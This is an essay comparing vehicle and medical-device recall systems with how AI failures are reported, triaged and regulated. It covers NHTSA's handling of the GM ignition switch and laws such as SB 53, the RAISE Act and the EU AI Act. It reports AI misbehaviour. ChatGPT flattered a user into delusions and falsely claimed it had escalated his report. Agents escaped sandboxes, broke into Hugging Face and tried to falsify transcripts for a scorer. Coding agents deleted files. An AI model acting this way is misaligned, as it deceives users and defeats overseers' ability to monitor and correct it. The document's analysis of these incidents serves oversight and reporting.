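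Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, found a similar pattern among the six largest carmakers between 1980 and 1998. The government was more likely to initiate large recalls and recalls for less hazardous defects, while carmakers were more likely to initiate cheap ones. A company that weighed the cost of a recall against the cost of getting caught would behave in much this way, quickly recalling a part that was cheap to replace and might kill someone, but putting off an expensive recall for a milder problem.

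### The owner who found the fault in 2005

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. When that happened, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering, power brakes and airbags. The recall grew to 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. By June 2015 GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

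NHTSA had been receiving evidence of the fault for more than ten years. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports that owners sent the agency 9,266 complaints about the recalled models between January 2003 and the recall. That figure includes complaints about other problems, and some that did concern the switch were too vague to help. But others were precise, such as a Saturn Ion driver's report in September 2003 that the engine had shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour.

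In June 2005 the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt wrote to GM and sent a copy of her letter to NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator. Her car had turned itself off three times on the road, and the dealer's service manager had reproduced the fault by bumping her keychain with his knee. "The problem is the ignition turn switch is poorly installed," she wrote, and she told GM that the fault called for a recall. GM recalled the car more than eight years later.

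Her letter did not stand out partly because GM and NHTSA's contractors had filed similar evidence under different headings:

| Evidence | What it described | Filed under |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's complaint, September 2003 | Knee hits keys, engine stops | Headlight switch, and "unknown or other" |
| GM employee's report, March 2005 | Knee hits key holder, engine stops | Engine and engine cooling |
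| GM repair bulletin, in NHTSA's files from February 2007 | Key turns by accident, car loses electrical power | Steering |
| GM employee's report, May 2007 | Knee hits key ring, ignition turns off | Electrical |
| GM's report on a fatal crash | Switch in the wrong position, airbags fail | None of the listed parts |

This is much the same mistake as splitting one Windows bug across several buckets, except that here people chose the labels. A search for ignition problems would have missed most of this evidence.

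After a fatal Cobalt crash in Wisconsin, a state trooper's report connected the ignition switch to the airbag failure. It noted that the switch seemed to have been in the "accessory" position, which prevented the airbags from inflating, and mentioned five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalt ignitions turning off during driving. NHTSA received the report from GM in 2007, and two of its employees reviewed it, but neither recorded the link. One noticed the switch position in data from the car's crash recorder but blamed the airbag failure on a delay between the car's first and last impacts.

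NHTSA's staff had treated the stalling engines and the failed airbags as separate problems. In November 2007 a panel decided not to investigate the airbags. It believed the airbags had not deployed because the drivers had not worn seatbelts and the cars had left the road. The auditors attribute this belief to a flawed understanding of how airbags work. An investigator also argued that owners complained about these airbags no more often than about those in comparable cars. But drivers complain about airbags for many reasons, so a car with an unusual defect can still draw an ordinary number of complaints.

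The panel asked for someone to watch for further cases. The employee given this task left in 2008, and nobody took it over. In 2012, GM switched most of its documents to a newer Word format, which NHTSA's screening software could not read. As a result, staff reviewed only one of 13 relevant reports before the recall, and did not notice the problem until afterwards.

The auditors had the benefit of hindsight. They also did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it should have, so we can't tell from the audit how much of the blame belongs to the company. But NHTSA had an owner's diagnosis, a police report that agreed with it and crash data that supported both, and it failed to combine them, so the delay clearly did not come from a lack of reports.

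### A few seconds for each complaint

In 2014 NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints, or about 330 per working day. One employee screened them first but spent roughly half the day on other work, which left four hours, or 44 seconds per complaint. The screener passed on about 10% to eight colleagues for a closer look. In the last year or so before the GM recall, NHTSA received 926 complaints about the recalled models, and the screener passed on 27, or 3%. Eleven of those alleged that front airbags had failed, but the colleagues who received them saw no trend or only a minimal hazard.

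The complaints were often inaccurate or incomplete. The screener estimated that owners named the wrong part of the car in 50–75% of complaints, and that about 25% contained too little information to reveal a safety problem. Owners using NHTSA's online form had to choose from 18 undefined categories and could not submit photographs or police reports. A driver whose engine has stopped on a motorway can hardly know whether to blame the engine, the electrical system or the ignition switch. The form would have worked better if owners had described what happened and someone with more evidence had identified the part.

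Carmakers know far more about their cars than drivers do, but their reports had serious gaps too. They had to sort problems into 24 categories, though an average car has over 15,000 components. NHTSA declined to tell them which category to use, and its staff told the auditors that some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire. NHTSA could inspect carmakers' records but had never done so to check their reports, and its head of defect investigations said it relied on the "honor system".

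One carmaker left about 1,700 claims of death or injury out of the data it sent to NHTSA. In late 2011 or early 2012, NHTSA asked the company about inconsistencies, but it took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014. A recreational vehicle maker failed to send its data for over ten years, although NHTSA had discovered this in 2004. A regulator that relies on companies' data therefore needs a way to check it. Owners' complaints can help, since an injury that appears in a complaint but not in the company's data is a reason to ask questions.

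NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations, so these figures describe the agency as it was in 2015. Software could also take over some of the screening. *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, by Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues, tested a program that raises an alarm when complaints about one part of one model rise above their usual level. It would have raised an alarm an average of 7.4 years before the recall for 19 of the 24 vehicles in GM's ignition recalls.

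The GM alarms are impressive, but the program raised 15,490 alarms from complaints to NHTSA between 1996 and 2025, or about 530 a year. NHTSA influenced an average of only 110 recalls a year between 2005 and 2025. Someone would have had to pick out the GM alarms from many others, half of which rested on eight complaints or fewer. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that many alarms never lead to a recall and that many recalls come without a rise in complaints. They also tested the program on a case they already knew the agency had missed.

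### How long companies take to decide

Recall reports must include a chronology, so researchers can measure how long carmakers wait before a recall. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2021), in *The Recall Decision Exposed*, collected the chronologies of 2,120 recalls by 27 carmakers between 2009 and 2018. On average, the recall came 282 days after the company said it had learned of the defect. At GM, the delay ranged from 5 days to about seven years (2,581 days).

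Larger recalls took longer. The average delay was 125 days when a recall covered fewer than 100 vehicles and 571 days when it covered more than 500,000. Companies may delay large recalls because they cost more, but defects that affect many models may also take longer to investigate. Recalls that NHTSA influenced were slower than the others in nine of the ten years. Astvansh and colleagues suggest that the agency may step in when a carmaker is slow to act, but it may also get involved in the more difficult cases.

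These delays are accurate only if carmakers are honest about when they learned of a defect. To check, Astvansh and colleagues searched more than 1.6 million complaints to NHTSA for any that described a recalled defect before the date the carmaker gave. They found such complaints for only 21 recalls, or 1%. If that is right, carmakers usually learn of a defect before public complaints reveal it, perhaps from suppliers, their own tests or warranty claims.

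The real share is probably higher, because the search counted a complaint only if it named the same part as the recall. NHTSA's screener thought at least half of complaints named the wrong part. If the agency had filed a complaint about an ignition switch under headlights, the search would not have matched it to an ignition switch recall. The search therefore works worst for misfiled complaints, which a regulator is also most likely to overlook.

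Çolak and Bray (2016) studied the link between complaints and recalls more directly. According to Astvansh and colleagues, Çolak and Bray searched the text of complaints to NHTSA for signs of defects, then related these signs to the number of voluntary and mandatory recalls in the following period. This approach can test whether complaints help predict recalls, but it is harder to tell whether complaints cause recalls, because a failing part also leads to warranty claims, which the carmaker sees whether or not anyone writes to NHTSA.

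### When managers expect the customer to catch the defect

According to the University of Illinois, company executives in the American medical device industry usually decide whether and when to recall a product. The Food and Drug Administration issues guidelines but relies on companies to start the recall. Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018) therefore tested managers' judgement in *The decision to recall*. They gave recall decisions to 167 managers at a large device company, then repeated the experiment with 614 people online.

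Managers were less likely to recall a device if a physician could detect the defect before using it on a patient. In another experiment, 372 online participants expected a detectable defect to do less harm, and this influenced them more than the cost of the recall did. George Ball's explanation is that managers seem to trust physicians to screen out defects for the company (Medical Xpress, 2018).

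This trust is reasonable if physicians catch nearly all the defects, but it can backfire if they don't. Suppose a company has sold 1,000 defective devices. If physicians cannot detect the defect, managers recall the devices 80% of the time, so an expected 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 patients receive one. If physicians can detect it, managers recall the devices only 60% of the time. The expected number then falls to 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 40 if physicians catch 90% of the defects, but rises to 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 280 if they catch only 30%. With these invented recall rates, patients are worse off if physicians catch fewer than half of the defects.

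An AI developer could make the same mistake by adding a notice to every answer telling users to check it, then treating wrong answers as less urgent. In the experiment with exam problems, participants accepted about half of the wrong answers, even though they knew their task was to judge the answers. A developer who relies on users to catch failures should first measure how many they catch.

Ball and colleagues also found that managers were more likely to recall a device when they understood the root cause of its defect. Similarly, the head of NHTSA's screening division expected staff to find a root cause before proposing an investigation, although the agency's lawyers said that a severe problem needed either a root cause or a high enough frequency, not both. Looking for the cause makes sense because a company that does not know it may replace the wrong part, but customers remain at risk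 during the search.

Unlike carmakers with a faulty ignition switch, AI developers can often restore an earlier version before they understand what went wrong. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days and published its fuller explanation later.

A study of 2,144 device recalls from 2002 to 2015, summarised by Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, found that companies whose chief executives owned more of their stock were slower to recall devices, especially for severe defects. Investors then punished those companies more heavily for the delay. Research described by Auburn University found that the amount and tone of news coverage influenced carmakers' voluntary recalls, but that this influence was weaker for companies whose cars were highly rated. A popular AI company may similarly find it easier to ignore complaints, at least for a while.

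### Why owners do not get the repair

A recall does not make anyone safer until somebody repairs or removes the product. For vehicles recalled between 2014 and 2024, the average completion rate (the share of vehicles repaired) varied between 61.5% (2021) and 73.4% (2024), without a steady trend. These rates count repairs over at least five quarters, so most owners of unrepaired vehicles had more than a year to respond.

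Carmakers had a final repair ready within 60 days in 79% of vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025. These recalls covered only 53% of all recalled vehicles, so larger recalls tended to take longer here as well.

NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) identifies a car's age as the main reason for low completion rates. Around 87% of recalled cars up to three years old get repaired, partly because their owners still take them to the dealer for servicing. Older cars change hands, and their new owners may never receive the recall letter. One carmaker found that about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not be getting its notices. In a door-to-door trial, nearly half of the registration details were wrong.

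Owners who get the letter may still not act on it. GAO found that they are more likely to act if the repair is convenient and they consider the defect dangerous. Some wrongly believe they will have to pay. For the Takata airbags, NHTSA made carmakers contact owners at least once a month by several means, and some carmakers sent mechanics to people's homes or lent them a car. Carmakers repaired almost 80% of the affected vehicles this way, well above the usual rate, but it took a great deal of effort.

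The rates are much lower for products without a register of owners. For child seats, tyres and other equipment recalled between 2021 and 2024, the yearly averages ranged from 5.3% to 57.3%, and most were below 30%. NHTSA attributes the difference mainly to state registration of cars, which makes their owners easier to find than the owners of child seats.

Most household products have no such register either. In the US, the Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees them. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and shops must report a potentially dangerous defect to the commission within 24 hours of having good evidence of it. Including shops is useful because customers often return broken products to them, so a shop may learn of a defect before the manufacturer does. Similarly, a hospital or bank that runs an AI system may learn of a failure before the developer does.

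The commission also has a public website, SaferProducts.gov, where people can report dangerous products. In 2015 it accepted up to 25 photographs or documents with each report, while NHTSA's site accepted none. Photographs can show damage that customers would find hard to describe, much as a trace can show what an AI agent did.

After the commission and a company announce a recall, the company may have no way to reach someone who paid cash for a toaster years ago. Other owners may decide that a cheap product isn't worth the trouble of returning. Some will throw it away, which removes the danger but doesn't count as a repair. Low completion rates for cheap products therefore make it seem that more are still in use than really are. Completion rates for cars have the same problem, because some owners have scrapped or exported theirs.

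### Recalling an AI model

Some AI systems already come under recall law because they are parts of vehicles. Between 2022 and 2025, Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox all recalled automated driving systems. Recall law treats a dangerous mistake in such a system much like a faulty brake, whereas AI incident laws cover only some chatbot and coding agent failures.

Carmakers can also repair some defects with software updates sent over the internet. In 2024 they recalled about 6.8 million vehicles that these updates could at least partly repair, including 5.1 million Teslas. NHTSA officials told GAO that these recalls have very high completion rates because owners have to do very little.

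An AI model that runs on its developer's servers is even easier to repair. When the developer changes it, every user gets the new version without installing anything. A model that people have downloaded to their own computers is more like a child seat. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it often doesn't know who has the old one and cannot make them replace it. Some users will also have modified their copies or built them into other products.

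A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose *N* copies of a product each fail at a rate of *f* per day. The company takes *t* days to release a repair, which immediately reaches a share *c* of the copies. The others stay in use for another *s* days. The expected number of failures after the company learns of the flaw is

failures = N × f × [t + (1 − c) × s]

With a million copies and one failure per million copies per day, *N* × *f* is 1. The delay of 282 days is the carmakers' average, and the other figures are illustrative:

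| Case | Days to repair (*t*) | Share repaired (*c*) | Further days in use (*s*) | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical car recall | 282 | 66% | 1,000 | 622 |
| Faster car recall | 30 | 66% | 1,000 | 370 |
| Hosted model, slow decision | 282 | 100% | – | 282 |
| Hosted model, fast decision | 30 | 100% | – | 30 |
| Downloaded model, fast decision | 30 | 20% | 1,000 | 830 |

The remaining failures of a hosted model all happen before the repair, so the developer can reduce them most by recognising the flaw and acting on it sooner. When people have downloaded the model, even a very quick developer may achieve little unless it can reach those who run the copies.

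Repairing hosted models is more complicated in practice. Some business customers stay on an older version because a new one might disrupt their work, so the developer may have to repair several versions. A bad update can also harm all users at once, whereas a mechanic's mistake damages one car. Developers can limit this risk by releasing a repair to a small share of users first, though the others then have to wait longer for it.

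A patient may still be following a chatbot's dangerous advice about a medicine after the developer has corrected the model. Product recalls are a useful comparison because they combine a repair with a warning. A developer with users' account details could warn the people who received the advice, but it would first have to identify their conversations, which raises privacy problems.

An AI developer can also repair a hosted model overnight without telling anyone what was wrong or when it found out. A bank that relied on the faulty version then won't know that it should review its past decisions. A carmaker has to ask owners to bring in their cars, so it cannot keep a recall secret, and outsiders can use its chronology to calculate how long it waited.

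Developers of downloadable models could keep a voluntary register of deployers, so that they could warn a hospital or bank running a copy about serious flaws. Large organisations would have good reason to join, since they may be liable for harm their copy does. Many individuals would not bother, and people who use a model for fraud would have reason to stay off the register. It would also need regular updates, as carmakers have found with the owners of older cars.

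## How reports of AI failures are received and handled today

A register of deployers would help a developer send warnings to the organisations that run its models. Reports of failures have to travel the other way, and they can take several routes:

| Route | Evidence it carries | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | A rating, sometimes with a comment and the conversation | Mostly software, with staff looking at totals and samples |
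| Support form | The user's own account and any attached files | An automated screener, then support staff |
| Safety or security form | Answers to set questions, often with steps to reproduce the failure | Specialists at the developer or a bounty platform |
| Public incident database | A description of the harm, often with news articles | The database's editors, then anyone |
| Regulator's form | The date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies | Government officials |

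Developers also search users' chats themselves, which does not depend on anyone sending a report.

### What happens to a thumbs-down

A developer can learn from a thumbs-down that a user disliked an answer, but not whether the answer was false, rude or just unwelcome. The rating is much more useful if the conversation comes with it, as Anthropic's engineers found when the quality of Claude's responses declined in August 2025.

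Some developers also pay people to read chats. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors for this. A contractor reads what a real user wrote, summarises what the user seems to have wanted, and rates and criticises several answers from ChatGPT. Contractors do not see usernames, though they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier chats. OpenAI first uses software to remove personal details, but it misses some. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human reviewers to improve its models.

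Contractors' ratings can improve future answers, but they do little for a user who has already received a bad one. The contractor has to guess what the user wanted, cannot tell what the user did with the answer, and doesn't know whom to contact. Contractors are supposed to pass on chats that raise safety concerns, which may occasionally lead to an investigation, but their main job is to produce ratings.

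### Training on users' approval

A developer can investigate what led to a thumbs-down or use the rating to train the model to give fewer answers of that kind. Training on ratings is riskier because users sometimes like wrong answers. OpenAI believes such training contributed to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Training on human approval usually makes well-rated answers more likely while keeping the model fairly close to its earlier behaviour. In the standard mathematical version, the probability of an answer *y* after training is

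new(y) ∝ old(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where *r*(*y*) is the answer's average rating and *β* determines how closely the model must keep to its old behaviour. Suppose people ask a chatbot about business plans that are going to fail. If it tells them so, 60% approve of the answer. If it praises the plan, 80% approve. With *β* at 0.1, a model that praised 10% of these plans before training will praise 45% of them afterwards.

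The overall approval rate will rise from 62% to 69%. A manager who looked only at ratings would think the model had improved, even though it gives more than four times as many wrong answers as before. Keeping some users' ratings out of the training data would not reveal the problem, because those users would like the praise too. The developer needs a measure that does not depend on users' approval, such as a set of business plans whose outcomes it already knows.

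When developers use a rating only as evidence, a user who dislikes a correct diagnosis does not teach the model to give a more comforting one. Someone with medical knowledge can read the conversation and decide that the answer was right. But this approach finds only failures that users dislike, so it would miss most of the bad answers that users praise.

Paid reviewers can help because they have less reason to enjoy flattery meant for someone else. Internal documents that Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. But a model trained on the contractors' ratings may learn to please them instead, and they cannot check every claim either.

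### Allan Brooks tries to report ChatGPT

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced a user named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet's security and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the full transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). The transcripts run to more than a million words.

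When Brooks realised after nearly a month that the chatbot had misled him, he wanted OpenAI to fix it for other people. He first told ChatGPT, which replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT claimed that his distress had automatically set off an internal alarm and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

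None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review and cannot see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. A user who believed these promises would have had no reason to send a real report. Another distressed user, who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025, believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks was sceptical enough to write to OpenAI's support team. He described severe psychological effects, offered the transcripts, and said that ChatGPT had encouraged him to build science-fiction weapons and contact the National Security Agency. He received an automated screening message, then instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored about him.

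Brooks wrote again and asked for someone from the safety or legal team. This time OpenAI replied that chatbots can make mistakes and suggested that he give bad answers a thumbs-down. He had a million words of evidence, and a thumbs-down could convey almost none of it. He then sent files of excerpts, but still got no sign that anybody had read his reports or passed them to someone who could change the model.

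Brooks had noticed the failure, collected the evidence and reported it to the right company, so his report failed at triage. Better instructions for users would not have helped him. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests software could have found the conversation without Brooks's complaint, though OpenAI may not have been running those tools on his chats in May.

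Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of what they can do and regularly testing whether they describe their abilities honestly. This would be fairly cheap for a developer, and it would have prevented the first part of Brooks's experience. ChatGPT could then have given him the address of the support form.

The second part would cost more to fix, and Adler acknowledges that OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If one in 10,000 wrote to support each week and each message took five minutes to read, OpenAI would need about 190 full-time staff to read them all. If one in 1,000 wrote, it would need about 1,900. The one-in-10,000 rate is an assumption, but it suggests that OpenAI, which already employs hundreds of contractors to read chats, might be able to afford to have a person read every message. A cheaper option would be to send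 every message that mentions psychological harm, injury or death straight to trained staff.

### Staff who review flagged chats

In a 2025 statement quoted by Techdirt, OpenAI said that when it detects users who are planning to harm others, a small team reviews their chats. The team can ban accounts, and OpenAI may contact the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

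Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Sarah, who used to do this kind of work, felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living. The group has much better evidence than the support team because it can see what both the user and the chatbot wrote. A backlog matters more here than in most bug reporting, since a review that comes a week late may be useless to the person in danger.

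The process in OpenAI's statement is designed to find dangerous users, not flaws in the model. Banning someone who plans an attack may protect potential victims, but if ChatGPT helped with the plan, it may also help the next person who asks. Brooks was not planning to hurt anyone, so the process would not have covered him. Reviewers could use the same chats to find both dangerous users and model flaws if they recorded what the chatbot did wrong as well as what the user intended.

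Some users may stop confiding in a chatbot if they know that staff can read their messages, and they may turn to another product with fewer safeguards. Techdirt argues that lawsuits over chatbot harms push companies towards this kind of surveillance.

### Why specialists also struggle to report flaws

Even experts have struggled to get their warnings acted on, much as an ordinary user might if support staff don't recognise a complaint's importance. Months before OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes in July 2026, two employees warned top executives about the company's security. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), executives told them testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI also reportedly dismissed, at least initially, security flaws that independent researchers had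 found. It now says it acts promptly on such reports.

Deng and colleagues suggest that users give a company time to fix a flaw before making it public. This practice comes from software security, where it is called *coordinated disclosure*. If a flaw affects several companies' products, a coordinator such as CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, can contact all the companies. Researchers have proposed extending the practice to all AI flaws, including biased answers and unsafe advice as well as security holes.

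A flaw in one AI model often exists in others. For example, a prompt that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often works on its competitors. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations could need a day or more to fill in the forms. The first company to receive the report could warn the others, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

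Their survey of 12 reporting systems also found that the forms differ in what a person may report. Some accept only security vulnerabilities, and others accept only incidents that have already happened. Google's programme defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three, and it sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Someone who has found a flaw therefore has to classify it before knowing where to send it.

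Reporting forms often leave out details that developers need. People can use Claude through Anthropic's website, through another company's product such as Cursor, or by connecting to the model directly, and each may run a different version with different settings. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. One of the 2025 bugs hardly affected customers who used Claude through Google's cloud service, so a report that mentioned only "Claude" would have omitted one of the best clues, the platform.

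Of the 12 systems the survey compares, eight share or coordinate reports with other organisations, and nine allow public disclosure. The only one that does neither is OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content, which is one of the forms an ordinary user is most likely to need. OpenAI's bounty programme for security researchers allows both.

A few failures are dangerous to document. For example, if an image generator produces sexual material involving children, the person who reports it may break the law by keeping or sending the picture. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database had guidance for this situation.

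### Public incident databases

A user who gets no useful reply from a company can turn to a public database. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities involving any company's system. Its form has 19 fields, seven of them required, and people can report anonymously. The OECD runs a similar collection, as does AIAAIC, an independent project that tracks harms from AI and algorithms.

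These databases give other people a chance to notice a pattern, which a private complaint to OpenAI does not. But their editors cannot see a company's traces or make it fix anything. Many entries come from news articles, so a failure that interests journalists is more likely to appear than a common but dull one.

The databases are also difficult to compare because they categorize harm differently. The OECD and AIAAIC each developed their own categories, while the AI Incident Database has drawn on a different set. The AI Incident Database has an entry for Shumer's lost files, and the OECD's database has one for the PocketOS deletion. To count deletions by coding agents, someone would need to search both, match their categories and remove duplicates.

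### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI, a reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, tries to solve several of these problems with a single form. It works like this:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual material with children.
2. If the last answer is yes, the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which further questions appear.
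3. The reporter fills in six required fields and can add more, up to 30 in total.
4. The site suggests recipients, such as the model's developer, security agencies and incident databases.
5. The reporter downloads the finished report, chooses who should get it, and sends it to them from the same page.

The report is in a standard format that software can read, so recipients can sort it automatically. The site does not store the report or require the reporter's identity unless the reporter chooses otherwise. This protects privacy, but it also means that FLARE-AI cannot count how many people have reported the same flaw. A database could do this if reporters chose to send it copies.

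Much of step 5 does not work yet. When Zhu and colleagues released the demonstration on 1 July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it. For other recipients, the site produces a list and a file that the reporter can send. It does not format reports to meet any particular regulator's requirements.

FLARE-AI's design draws on advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the organisations were in North America or Europe, and the consultation focused on people who already work with AI flaws. Security researchers also tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, which helped remove confusing terms and add missing options. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or more repairs, or whether someone like Brooks would find it easy to use.

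When every report goes to many organisations, they all receive the bad ones too. Suppose 100 worthless reports arrive each day and each takes ten minutes to reject. If 12 organisations assess all of them separately, they spend a total of 200 hours a day. If one coordinator assesses them first, the total is about 17 hours. After curl's experience with AI-written reports, organisations might reasonably want such a coordinator before they agree to receive every report. But if the coordinator rejected a valid report by mistake, no organisation would receive it.

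### What the law requires

Reporting to FLARE-AI or a public database is voluntary. Some laws require companies to report certain failures to the government:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | What the public can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report a critical safety incident |
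| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Report a critical safety incident |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, with a separate duty for deployers | Usually 15 days, ten for a death and two for the most urgent cases | Complain to an authority about a breach of the Act |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Without undue delay | Companies that build on the model can complain to the EU's AI Office |

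The text of California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a very high bar. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a *critical safety incident* must involve one of the following:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision
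- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of, access to or tampering with a model's weights (its learned settings) that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

Codex's deletion of Shumer's files, the PocketOS outage and Brooks's delusions all fall far short of this threshold. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. It caused no known injuries, but the agents tried to falsify transcripts that they expected a scorer to read. They did so during a test of hacking skill, not deception, and lawyers could argue about whether this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

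Members of the public can report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but they have to explain why it qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, which people outside the company will seldom know. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The law also requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them, but it sets no standard for how they handle the messages.

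Even the reports that the office reviews remain mostly hidden. The public cannot obtain them through records requests, and lawmakers may receive them with alleged trade secrets blacked out (CalMatters, 2025). The first yearly summary, which will combine incidents and remove identifying details, is due on 1 January 2027. The police officer who investigated the fatal Cobalt crash could look up other drivers' complaints on NHTSA's website, but nobody could do the same with California's reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the consequences of a report are unclear.

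New York's RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk the same way California's law does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final version, signed in March 2026, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to enforce the law. The public will be able to use the office's reporting form, according to IRMI, an insurance industry publisher. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, one of the law's sponsors says that it also gives wider access to incident reports than California's law.

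New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but both periods begin only when the company recognises an incident. Under a memo from Governor Kathy Hochul, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If that takes 200 days, the report to the government is due 203 days after the incident in New York and 215 days after it in California. Carmakers' five-day deadline allows the same delay.

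Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any US state, according to a July 2026 article by Morrison Foerster. If auditors can examine internal records, they may find incidents that the company overlooked or chose not to classify as such, which the reporting deadlines alone would not uncover.

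The EU's AI Act covers more ordinary harms. Its definition of a *serious incident* includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must report such incidents to the national authority. Providers must report infrastructure disruptions and widespread breaches within two days.

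Article 26 adds a reporting duty for deployers that the three American laws lack in this form. If a bank in Europe discovers that a supplier's credit model illegally discriminates against women, it must immediately tell the supplier and then the authorities. A bank that would otherwise keep quiet for fear of lawsuits would have to weigh that risk against the penalty for not reporting. But the duty applies only once the bank has found the discrimination, which gives a reluctant bank some reason not to look.

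These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. If ChatGPT seriously harmed the mental health of a user in Europe, OpenAI might have to report it under that rule, but the user would have no equivalent form to fill in. A person can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but they must first suspect that a company broke a rule, and someone harmed by a chatbot may know only about the harm.

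### When no company sees the failure

The American laws make the company that trained the model responsible for reporting. This makes sense for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer has the logs and can fix the problem. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang argue that it works badly for agents and for open models, which anyone can download and run. They wrote the paper for the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, in response to New York's law.

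Suppose a hospital uses a scheduling agent that a small software company built on another company's downloadable model. The agent, which runs on a rented server, cancels appointments that patients still need. The model's developer receives no logs and may not know that the hospital exists. The software company can change the agent's instructions but not how the model was trained, and the server's owner sees only how much computing power the agent uses. The hospital's staff know about the missed appointments but may not know who made the model. A law that applies only to the model's developer would put the duty on the company that knows least about the failure.

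Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain. They also want the law to judge a system's risk by how independently it acts, where people use it and what tools it can control, rather than by the computing power used to train it. A computing threshold is easy to check, but it misses models that are highly capable despite using less computing power. It also treats a model that only answers questions the same as one that can move money.

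The strongest evidence for their case is that these systems are already common and can be dangerous. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models people can run on their own computers could power a worm, a program that spreads between devices. The worm changed its strategy as it spread. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. About half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unrestricted environments, and most could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

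Companies can also overlook incidents on their own systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Matias and Zhang write, AI developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. If companies with full access to their logs missed these, the publisher of a downloadable model will miss far more. Matias and Zhang also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators.

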